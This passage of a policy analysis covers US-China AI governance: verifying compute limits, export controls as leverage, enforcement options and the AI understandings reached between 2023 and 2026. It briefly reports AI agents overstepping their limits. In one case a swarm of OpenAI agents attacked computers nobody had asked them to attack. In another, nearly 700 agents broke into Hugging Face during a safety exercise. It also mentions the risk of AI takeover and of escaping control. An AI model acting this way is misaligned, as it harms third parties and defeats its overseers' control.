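Both sides would have to examine a sample of devices rather than every one. For example, if someone had altered 1% of a large batch, a random check of 300 devices would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device. If someone had altered only one device in 10,000, the same check would probably miss it. That risk might be acceptable for a sensor that watches one rack of chips, but not if a single altered device could leak a valuable model.

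Separate chip supply chains could help with verification. A data centre could connect an American-made sensor and a Chinese-made one to the same power cable, so that neither government controlled both sensors. If the readings disagreed, both governments would know that one sensor was faulty or that someone had interfered with it. Sensors do not need the most advanced chips, so both countries could make their own.

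The devices are far from ready. Engineers would have to redesign equipment that manufacturers now sell in the same package as the chips before a device could see all the traffic between them. If the traffic is encrypted, the verifier also needs the key. Sensors are easier to add but less precise, because the verifier has to infer a chip's work from outside measurements. Baker and colleagues estimate that strict monitoring might need one device for each chip, or millions in all. Using one per rack would be cheaper but would make it easier to hide work, adding to the uncertainty from any error in the count.

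Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one design, a secure processor called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG). It sits beside an AI chip and can save copies of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. In 2024 they thought developers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in research grants for such devices in 2024, a modest sum for hardware that might end up in every large data centre.

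### Rerunning the declared work

Compute accounting, which the first section described, depends on rerunning part of the declared work. The developer would hand over its training code, data and intermediate versions of the model. If the rerun did not roughly match the declared results, the developer might have reported the wrong data or invented the run. A dishonest developer could still prepare data that reproduced a false result, so Baker and colleagues want further tests to detect such data.

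The trusted facility for these reruns could be a small data centre that both sides secure. The verifier would supply and guard the computers inside, while the inspected country would control the room around them, search everyone who left and limit how much data could get out. The verifier might receive only a yes or no for each test.

If both blocs used the same chip supplier, the verifier could equip the test facility with chips from a manufacturer it trusted that also matched those in the inspected data centre. But a model trained on Huawei processors may not give exactly the same results on Nvidia ones, because different chips round numbers and order calculations differently. The verifier would have to either allow for a larger mismatch, which a cheat could exploit, or run the test on Huawei chips that might contain a backdoor.

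Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer convert its code to run on the verifier's hardware, and that the verifier separately test a small number of the developer's chips to learn how they behave. The verifier could also simulate those chips in software, but one expert told the team that this takes about 10,000 times as much computing, so it would be practical only for tiny samples.

### Employees and intelligence agencies

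Verification methods that rely on people do not depend on who made the chips. Large AI projects involve many employees, any of whom might reveal a violation. Meta credited 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models and Google 1,254 to the first Gemini models, and neither list appears to include everyone who built or maintained the data centres. Under an agreement, verifiers could meet employees regularly in private and offer rewards for information. They could also interview staff who did not intend to report anything and look for contradictions in their answers.

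Governments can set up such programmes quickly. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a 2026 bill that would give people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. It would also protect them from dismissal and require investigators to act on credible reports within 60 days. The Senate passed the bill and sent it to the House.

A Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project would take a much greater risk than an American reporting an employer to the Commerce Department. The project could employ a small, carefully chosen staff and watch them closely. AI systems that write code and run experiments may also reduce the number of people involved. Separation also cuts off business contacts who could be informants, such as foreign engineers who install equipment or salespeople who notice an odd order.

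Spies and intercepted messages can reveal violations without the rival's permission. Intelligence agencies have often told the IAEA about violations that its inspectors did not find. But other countries cannot easily check an intelligence claim, and Beijing would probably reject an accusation that rested only on secret American intelligence.

Combining verification methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each had a 30% chance of catching a cheat would together have about a 66% chance, which is what each side needed in the previous section's example. If one compromised chip design defeated two of the methods at once, the chance would fall to 30%. Baker and colleagues note that normal computer security assumes at least some of the designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users are honest, but a state with a complete domestic supply chain could order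 all of them to cooperate in a deception.

Combining human and technical methods makes verification more resilient because secretly altering a chip design requires the involvement of people. A former chip industry employee told Baker and colleagues that many people at a manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing design. An informer could therefore expose a deception that no sensor had detected.

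### What the rivals could research together

Neither country is likely to trust monitoring equipment that the other designed alone. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* compares four kinds of joint work and finds that researching verification and writing common procedures are less risky than sharing infrastructure or testing models. It judges risk by whether the work could make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival more, reveal other secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm.

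Research on proving how much compute a training run used would probably not improve the model. Common procedures are even safer if they contain only what both sides already know. The two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident and what a report should contain, or on general standards for protecting model weights, without describing their own security systems. Either side might, however, write standards to favour its own companies.

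Model testing is more sensitive. Experts who test whether a model can help with a cyberattack need to know how to get the best performance out of it, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own models. They may also need details of weapons or vulnerable networks. Tests for false or biased answers would reveal less. The risk with shared computing facilities is that one partner might use them for its own projects or tamper with them.

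An engineer working for one government could hide a flaw in a joint verification design that later allowed that government to fake compliance. Researchers could publish the design and pay outsiders to find flaws, but publication might also help cheats. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) admits that verification research could serve as a guide for evaders. Baker and colleagues think it may be best to publish some methods and keep others secret.

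Separate chip supply chains limit which verification projects rival blocs can work on together. Research on security features inside a processor may require knowledge of its design, which companies want to keep secret and export controls may cover. External sensors and inspection rules should be easier to share. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists tested methods for measuring nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Later, the Open Skies Treaty allowed surveillance flights with sensors of a fixed resolution, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft before take-off. A similar AI project could begin with a few old chips and a power sensor that both sides had built.

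### Whether algorithmic progress makes compute limits obsolete

Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed limit on compute becomes less effective every year. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves each year. A model that needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations today would need about 6 × 10²⁵ after three years. The 20,000 chips hidden by a 2% error in the earlier example could then train it in about 90 days instead of two years. To keep the delay at two years, the verifier would have to reduce the error to 0.25%, or 2,500 chips, even if the total number of chips stayed the same.

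Governments could lower the permitted amount of compute instead, but they would then have to inspect many more companies and data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Monitoring known chips should last longer because it does not depend on a site's size, though it becomes more expensive as the rules cover more operators.

Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a particular ability out of reach indefinitely. They think verification should cover the most advanced systems, which they expect to keep using thousands of chips. This could give governments time to study new dangers and prepare defences before cheaper systems acquired the same abilities. A compute limit might therefore be useful for several years, even if it could not last for decades.

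If governments needed more time, they could also restrict the experiments that produce better algorithms. Some of these experiments use a lot of compute, so inspectors might detect them the same way they would detect training runs. But a new algorithm may be only a few pages of code, and once a researcher has found it, inspectors can't reliably stop it from spreading.

Separation between the blocs makes it harder to adjust a limit on computing in time as methods improve. Chinese and American researchers still publish many of their methods, which gives each government some idea of how much computing a given ability requires. If the two blocs stopped sharing that research, one might discover a method that needs much less computing without the other knowing. Both could then comply with the same limit while one built a far more capable system.

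## Whether dependence gives leverage to reach and enforce a deal

A government that catches its rival cheating needs a way to make it stop. If the two countries trade, the government can withhold something its rival needs, and threatening to do so might also persuade a reluctant rival to negotiate in the first place. Neither works if the rival has already found another supplier.

### How a choke point becomes a weapon

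In May 2018, Trump pulled out of the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions, many of which applied to foreign companies with no presence in the United States. The sanctions had force largely because so much of the world's finance passes through American institutions. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) starts from this case to explain how economic networks give some states power over others.

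A network consists of nodes, such as banks or factories, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, because these offer lower costs, more partners and more experience. A few nodes therefore grow into hubs that almost everyone uses. Companies build hubs to make money, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it to collect the information that passes through. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. The government can also deny others access to the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

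To use a network hub as leverage, a state needs both legal authority over it and domestic institutions that can give the orders. The United States and its allies can oblige SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange transfers, to hand over data and to exclude a country's banks. American internet companies are just as central, and the US government can make them hand over information, but it has no institution that could order them to cut other states off. This kind of leverage, known as weaponised interdependence, reaches further than ordinary dependence between a buyer and a seller, because whoever controls a hub can interfere with trade between two other countries.

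Farrell and Newman expect such networks to resist change in the short to medium term, though not forever, and they note that these tools could be overused. Overuse gives buyers a reason to switch suppliers. Suppose losing a supplier would cost a company 100, and the company comes to believe there is a one-in-five chance of this happening. It will now pay up to 20 more for a supplier that no foreign government can cut off, even if the product is worse. Its money and feedback help the new supplier improve, so the next customer gives up less by switching, and the new supplier begins to grow through the same process that created the hub.

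### Chips and rare earths

Advanced chips fit this account closely. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia are hubs. The foreign direct product rule extends American authority to the first two, and BIS can issue the orders. Washington also learns from BIS licensing who is buying chips and, since November 2026, who is renting them.

The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output may still be growing, but more slowly than Nvidia's. The comparison is also a poor guide to whether China could withstand an embargo, because Nvidia supplies most of the world, while Huawei and others would only have to meet Chinese needs. Still, with so little output, Huawei would struggle to replace Nvidia abroad. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To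 Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* (2026) reports that Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government and that Washington hurried to make a counteroffer.

China's hub is rare-earth refining. Licensing lets Beijing refuse a sale, and the applications can show it which foreign companies need which metals. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that Washington had to "tread carefully" now that Beijing had such tools, and that American data centres also rely on many Chinese components. When he spoke, in September 2026, the Trump administration had held back from harsher action against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia. Two months later it issued the rule on rented compute, so the threat to rare-earth supplies may have delayed American controls but did not prevent them.

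Each government has given the other reasons to build substitutes. The first broad American controls probably strengthened China's effort to build its own chip industry, but they did not start it, since China was already funding that industry eight years earlier. Western countries now have to consider rebuilding whole mineral supply chains outside China.

### Negotiating from a lead

Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks the United States should slow its AI development while staying ahead of China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

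Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allowed.

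Chip controls matter to this plan because democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, notes that Amodei accepts this limit. NDTV reports that he wanted the lead to be "as large as possible". Chhabra (2025), another Anthropic representative, told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant factor Washington could control.

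Amodei described the bargaining side of this strategy in his 2024 essay, which The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) quotes. A coalition of democracies would block its adversaries' access to chips, use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world".

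ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the United States in AI, while The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece, says 2 to 3 months. ChinaTalk also estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work, for example by training on the outputs of American models or reusing methods that American laboratories have proved. On this estimate, following American work reduces China's lag by about seven months, and China would have less to follow if the United States slowed down.

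Giving up compute may also shrink a country's lead less than it seems. If the compute behind leading models grew fourfold each year, giving up half its compute would set a country back six months. If China kept its pace, that would erase nearly all of a US lead of 6 to 7 months, but ChinaTalk expects China to slow down as well. It concludes that the United States could probably slow down somewhat without an agreement and still keep its lead. If so, the United States needs leverage over China mainly for a longer or deeper slowdown.

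The main objection to Amodei's strategy is that it offers China little in return for signing. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the state-run Global Times that Amodei admits a slowdown will eventually need Chinese cooperation but still wants to widen the American lead. Xiang's summary is fair, though state media had reasons to quote critics.

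Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also support American pressure, but they do not think China will accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to threaten to throttle China to obtain a mutual slowdown. The difference matters because a threat works only if the target expects relief when it complies. If Washington intends to keep its controls whatever China signs, a deal would give China only a lower risk of disaster. That may be enough for China to accept a hotline, but a limit on training would require China to give up its chance of catching up.

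*The limits of a coalition of democracies*, published by the Japanese-founded Toda Peace Institute, argues that an AI system that escaped human control or an AI-designed disease would also harm countries outside the coalition, but that a closed group lacks the means to verify what those countries do and has little legitimacy with them.

### Controls and the loss of contact

Paul Triolo, who analyses Chinese technology policy, thinks American controls have made an agreement less likely. He argued in The Cairo Review in 2025 that global safety rules cannot work without the Chinese government and Chinese companies, and that Washington's campaign to slow them down had blocked progress towards such rules. Several leading Chinese AI organisations were on American blacklists, which made it harder for their researchers to attend international conferences.

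Triolo also thought the controls were failing to achieve their aims. They had cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars and led China to retaliate over minerals. He reports that Eric Schmidt admitted they had also sped up Chinese technology. Some supporters of the controls conceded that a clear American advantage might take a decade to appear. Triolo expected China's chip industry to have made huge progress by then, and AGI to be close well before that.

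He most feared that one government would come to believe the other was about to reach AGI. Leaders might then consider attacking data centres, and Beijing might move against Taiwan because American companies depend on chips made there. With little contact between the two governments, each would be more likely to misjudge how far ahead the other was.

Triolo wanted a standing channel between Washington and Beijing, full participation by both in a revived Bletchley process, and a place for Chinese companies in the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body. He also suggested relaxing controls on some technologies, such as chips for running finished models, as a confidence-building measure. Under this last proposal, the controls have some value as leverage because Washington can offer to relax them.

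Controls do not rule out talks, which counts against the strongest version of Triolo's argument. American and Chinese officials discussed warnings of AI accidents in the same week of November 2026 that Washington restricted rented compute. CoCom's embargo lasted through every major Soviet–American arms treaty up to 1991. Triolo's argument is more convincing for agreements that need inspection, because a state has more to fear from inspectors when its rival could use what they learn to tighten an embargo.

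### Selling chips to keep China dependent

A rival view is that the United States keeps its leverage only as long as it keeps selling chips to China, partly because of software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to Huawei's processors means rewriting code and retraining engineers. Each sale keeps a Chinese laboratory on CUDA and denies Huawei revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a television interview in July 2025 that Washington wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Kessler defended the H200 sales on similar grounds.

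On this view, Washington should sell chips good enough to discourage Chinese substitutes but not to let China catch up. It could threaten to stop the sales if China broke an agreement, and it could afford to carry out the threat because Nvidia expected customers elsewhere to buy whatever China did not.

China knows that buying these chips could make it dependent, however. NDTV reports that Beijing avoided H200s to develop its own industry, and most of the chips that reached Hong Kong were still waiting for Chinese import approval in November. A seller cannot make a customer dependent if the customer's government limits what it buys. The policy may still work for weaker products, since Chinese companies ordered millions of Nvidia's less powerful graphics cards. But a threat to withhold those would put less pressure on a Chinese project to train a leading model.

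Selling chips to China also means it would have more compute if it broke an agreement, because the chips keep working after deliveries stop. Renting would avoid this, because an American cloud company could end a Chinese customer's access the same day. The company could also see how much compute the customer used, so renting gives Washington both of Farrell and Newman's effects. The November rule restricts this kind of dependence. Washington reasonably feared what Chinese developers would do with the compute, but it also gave up some of its ability to observe and punish them.

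### The case against any agreement

Some American defence analysts oppose an AI treaty, so they do not want leverage to secure one. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China would gain from a treaty in two ways. American courts would enforce it against American companies, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. And because China is behind in models and hardware, it would benefit if others slowed down while it secretly sped up.

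Dodge and Hochberg also consider it a mistake to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email. They see no way for a treaty to cap the chips, electricity and engineers that countries compete over. As a warning, they cite Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision, because some of the material and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. They want Washington to deny technology to China and its partners as broadly as possible and develop its own as fast as it can.

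Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the choke points have a "half-life" of five to ten years. Taken literally, this means that 66% to 81% of the advantage would remain after three years, and 25% to 50% after ten. The figure deserves caution because, as they disclose, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote that part of their article, with their editing.

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, makes the broader argument about nuclear weapons that Washington wants to preserve the existing world order while Moscow and Beijing want to overturn it, so they mean different things by "stability". He repeats the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when countries need it least. Trachtenberg accepts talks with both rivals, though he expects the talks to reveal more disagreement and opposes turning them into negotiations. His argument would therefore allow a hotline.

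The Cold War is the main evidence against this position. The Soviet Union also wanted to replace the American-led order, and it cheated, but it still dismantled its intermediate-range missiles under the INF Treaty and addressed its ABM violations in 1989. Trachtenberg quotes Ronald Reagan's saying that countries arm because they mistrust each other, but Reagan signed the INF Treaty. Rivals with opposed ambitions can share a narrower interest, such as avoiding an accident that would harm both.

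Dodge and Hochberg's evidence also counts against their own alternative, a policy of denial. They cite a fraud case in Singapore over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. They conclude that nobody could enforce an AI treaty when existing controls leak this badly. But denial depends on stopping the same leaks, with no right to inspect anything in China. They call the policy unilateral, although it would also need the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea to keep cooperating for years.

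### What would punish a breach

Dodge and Hochberg are right that detecting a violation does not guarantee enforcement. Between the world wars, other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles, but none had the political will to punish it. The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise American officials on AI risk, told the podcast host Liron Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that enforcement tools should be ready before a deal. They think a treaty has no chance because the Senate would have to ratify it, and they expect Trump and Xi to make an emergency agreement only after an AI disaster kills many people. Ratification may be a smaller obstacle than they suggest, since Congress approved the 1972 freeze on missile launchers by simple majorities.

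#### A renewed embargo

An embargo works only if the violator still depends on the other side's goods. Even then, an embargo on chips takes effect slowly. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year and a share *s* of the new chips comes from abroad. If foreign deliveries stop and domestic ones continue as planned, then after *t* years the country has lost a fraction *s*(1 − 2⁻ᵗ) of the compute it would otherwise have had.

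| Time since the embargo | Compute lost if half of new chips are foreign | Compute lost if a tenth are foreign |
|---|---|---|
| 145 days | 12% | 2% |
| 1 year | 25% | 5% |
| 2 years | 38% | 8% |
| 3 years | 44% | 9% |

In the previous section's example, 145 days was long enough for 100,000 hidden chips to finish a very large training run. If an embargo had been imposed on the first day, the country would have lost at most an eighth of its compute by then, and the hidden chips would already have been running. The threat of an embargo could deter a government that planned to compete for many years, but an embargo could not interrupt a violation in progress. The threat would hardly deter any government once only a tenth of its new chips came from abroad.

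The example leaves out broken chips, spare parts and foreign chipmaking equipment. If Chinese factories still relied on ASML to service their machines, an embargo would hurt more because it would also reduce domestic production. The Match Act would end sales of such equipment to China before any breach, so Washington would have less left to cut off in response to one.

China could punish an American breach by withholding rare earths. Manufacturers need a steady supply of these metals, so the effects would appear as soon as stockpiles ran out. This would hurt car and missile makers more than AI laboratories, but disrupted missile production would still matter to the American government. This threat, too, will weaken if Western countries build their own refineries.

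#### The loss of reciprocal limits

The simplest punishment for a violation is for the other side to stop complying too. This requires no trade, only that the other side can resume development and that the violator would rather keep the agreement than race. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, during Trump's first term, because Russia had violated it. But it had publicly accused Russia in 2014, five years earlier, and Trachtenberg complains of systematic delay in confronting Russian violations.

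A similar delay could matter far more in AI, and it would not affect both sides equally. Suppose China is six months behind when both countries agree to stop developing larger models, and a side that cheats keeps progressing at the old pace. If China cheated for four months before anyone noticed, it would still be two months behind when the race resumed. If the United States did the same, its lead would grow to ten months. The threat to resume racing therefore protects the leader better than the follower. China would have reason to demand stronger guarantees than it gave the United States, or to keep its control over rare earths as its own guarantee.

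#### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a harsher deterrent in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a great power to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world through AI. That power could start with spying and covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run, then physically attack data centres if those failed. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and want governments to make it more stable by making clear what would provoke an attack.

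Sabotage does not depend on trade, so it would still be possible after a complete separation. But a government must first find the project and gain access to it, and separation would make this harder, since American agencies probably know less about Huawei's systems than about Nvidia's and would have fewer suppliers through which to get in. Separation might also make an attack more tempting. Farrell and Newman mention an argument by the political scientist Joseph Nye that states with entangled economies are less likely to launch cyberattacks because they would also hurt themselves. This restraint would be weaker between two separate technology systems.

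False alarms are a serious danger. If one large training run in 20 broke the rules, and intelligence agencies flagged 90% of violations but also 10% of permitted runs, about two alarms in three would concern a government that was obeying the agreement. Inspectors could clear up many of these cases, but without them an attacker would often punish a government that had complied. Triolo considers pre-emptive attacks on data centres one of the main ways the rivalry could turn into a war. The threat of attack also suits only extreme violations, because a threat to bomb a data centre over a late incident report would not be credible.

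### Evidence that could decide between the positions

These positions lead to different predictions. If pressure works, China should make concessions after controls tighten. If Triolo is right, it should make them after periods of easing and contact. If selling preserves leverage, Chinese companies should become more dependent when Washington allows sales.

The timing of export controls and agreements fits no single view of whether dependence gives leverage. China endorsed the Bletchley statement in November 2023, weeks after BIS tightened its chip rules. Xi accepted human control over nuclear weapons in November 2024, just before the next major round of controls. Beijing answered that round with a ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States. In autumn 2025 the American rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms preceded China's broadest mineral controls, and each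 government then suspended its measure. This last exchange is the clearest sign that choke points can force a government to back down, but both governments backed down only on trade restrictions, and neither accepted any limit on AI.

This is very weak evidence. Washington has changed its chip rules every year since 2022, so almost any Chinese concession will fall within a year of some American restriction whether or not the two are connected. China has made only a few concessions on AI, and it gave up little in making them. Leaders were also bargaining over tariffs and Taiwan at the same meetings, and American officials may have timed new controls around planned summits.

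The decision to license H200s is a slightly better test because it was a clear reversal. Beijing's reluctance to let them in counts against the idea that sales create dependence, at least for the most valuable chips. The two governments made some progress on AI in the following months, as Triolo would have expected, but they were in a trade truce at the time. The November rule allows the opposite test. If China continues the talks on AI accidents despite losing much of its rented compute, it will be harder to argue that controls prevent contact. If it breaks them off, other disputes could still be the reason.

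An explicit exchange would be better evidence than any of these dates, but Washington has never publicly offered to lift a particular chip control in return for a verified Chinese limit on AI. Until it does, nobody can know how much Beijing would concede for chips, or whether the United States would give up any of its lead to get a deal.

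## What Washington and Beijing have agreed while separating

The American and Chinese governments have kept talking about AI while separating their industries. Between November 2023 and November 2026, under two American presidents, they reached the understandings in the table below, none of which limits what either country may build.

| Occasion | What the two governments agreed | Form | Place on the ladder | What either could check |
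|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | To identify shared risks and keep talking | Written declaration with 26 other states and the EU | Communication | Attendance at later meetings |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing beyond an exchange of views | Separate statements | Communication | That the meeting took place |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Matching passages in separate statements | Rule on use | Almost nothing |
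| Beijing, May 2026 | Apparently, to improve communication about AI risks | Press accounts of the summit's results | Communication | Whether talks follow |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Separate statements | Communication, and the start of notification | Whether the other side answers |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions | A spoken account by the US Treasury secretary | Rule on use | Almost nothing |

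### From Bletchley to Lima

In the Bletchley Declaration, both governments accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to identify risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them and write domestic policies, which could differ by country. These promises required little more than sending people to conferences. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, which included the United States but not China, backed a plan to test powerful models before release.

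Two weeks later, Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their officials would hold talks on AI. The officials met only once before Biden left office, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House, who later testified before the Senate for Anthropic, led the American delegation with Seth Center of the State Department. Yang Tao, the diplomat in charge of North American affairs, led the Chinese delegation. The two sides issued no joint statement. The White House said its officials had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese foreign ministry said its officials had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI.

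The Lima understanding of 16 November 2024 is the most precise of the six. Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. They also promised to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but that wording is too vague to show whether either side has broken the promise.

Even the nuclear commitment covers only the final decision. Software could detect an incoming missile, choose the targets and recommend a launch, and both governments would still be keeping their word as long as a person gave the order. Neither can inspect the other's command system to check that a person does. Washington, at least, gave up little by agreeing, since it had declared the same policy on its own in 2022. The commitment probably matters mainly because Beijing had never before agreed to it with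 the United States.

### The Beijing and Washington summits

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. It is hard to establish what they agreed about AI at the first meeting, in Beijing in May. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication about AI risks among the combined results of the May and September summits. The clearer results from May were a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts and a new official phrase for the relationship, "constructive strategic stability". By September, Xi was telling Trump that the two countries could "continue" a dialogue on AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), so officials had presumably begun one by then.

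The Washington summit in late September produced more. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Bessent had focused on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before. It was unclear which incidents would count, or what the two governments would tell each other. Both governments confirmed the agreement and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, promised to speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

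Their accounts differ most over vocabulary. The White House claimed that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference could matter if the channel is for "SI incidents", because China could take the English words literally and argue that an accident with an ordinary model falls outside the agreement.

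The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted new curbs. Trump could accept the channel because it does not require American developers to slow down.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the next round to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An exchange about testing would only just reach the third rung of the ladder, because officials can describe how they test their models without letting anyone else test them.

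### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached a new agreement on military AI. His remarks, quoted at length in the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, contain two different commitments.

Bessent first stated a broad rule, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then gave narrower versions, saying that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general orders an offensive using drones that pick their own targets, the first rule would require a person to approve each strike, while the general's order would be enough to satisfy the last.

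The narrower reading would change very little, because both armies could continue with the drones they are developing. American policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every shot. China's 2018 definition of unacceptable weapons is too narrow to cover a drone with an off switch. In the same week, American diplomats in Geneva were opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons, which suggests that their president had not accepted the broader reading.

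The official Chinese account does not mention military decisions. Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels* reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington used almost the same words. Human control of AI could be taken to include weapons, so Xi's sentence does not contradict Bessent's. But Xinhua reports it as something Xi said the two countries should do, whereas the agreement it records is to write an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

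Trump's descriptions were looser than Bessent's. He told NBC that he and Xi both thought some limits on the technology were good, "at least" at a minimal level. Asked what minimal meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. He told Fox News that the two would work together on "reasonable" rules for safety. He does not mention a military commitment in either report.

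On 20 November the White House published a fact sheet on the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026). VOA reported the following week that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. Yet the leaders were evidently able to put a broad principle in writing on the day they met. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration that day stating that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

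The gap has a few possible explanations. Xi may have agreed in conversation but not wanted a text that his generals had not reviewed. Bessent may have made a general remark about human control sound firmer than it was, since he was presenting the trip's achievements on television. Or the two governments may be saving the wording for a later document. Until China confirms a military commitment, it is safest to report only that an American cabinet member says one exists.

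Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their enemies. Without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, he expects commanders under pressure to rely on the AI's advice. An officer who approves 50 recommended strikes in ten minutes has taken part in every decision, but has spent an average of only 12 seconds on each. Liao also thinks there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. Governments would need such scenarios to decide where a human has to step in, and they could develop them together without revealing how their weapons work.

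### How an incident channel would work

The channel agreed in September is more likely to be useful soon, but it did not yet have working rules when the leaders met in Shenzhen. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on 19 November that the two sides still had to settle the channel's details. Setting up a telephone line is easier than ensuring that officials find out about an incident, recognise it as one they promised to report, reach the right person on the other side and decide how much to tell.

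#### Domestic reporting

Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their main AI companies to report serious incidents at home. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires this of the largest developers, but they report to a state emergency office and usually have 15 days. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents give network operators only hours to report, though those rules were written for hacked computers, not for models that slip out of control.

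Even a strict deadline starts only when the company notices a problem. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during what was supposed to be a safety exercise. The attack ended on 13 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese company, Beijing might have spent that week investigating an American cyberattack before anyone in Washington knew there was a reason to contact Beijing.

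#### The threshold

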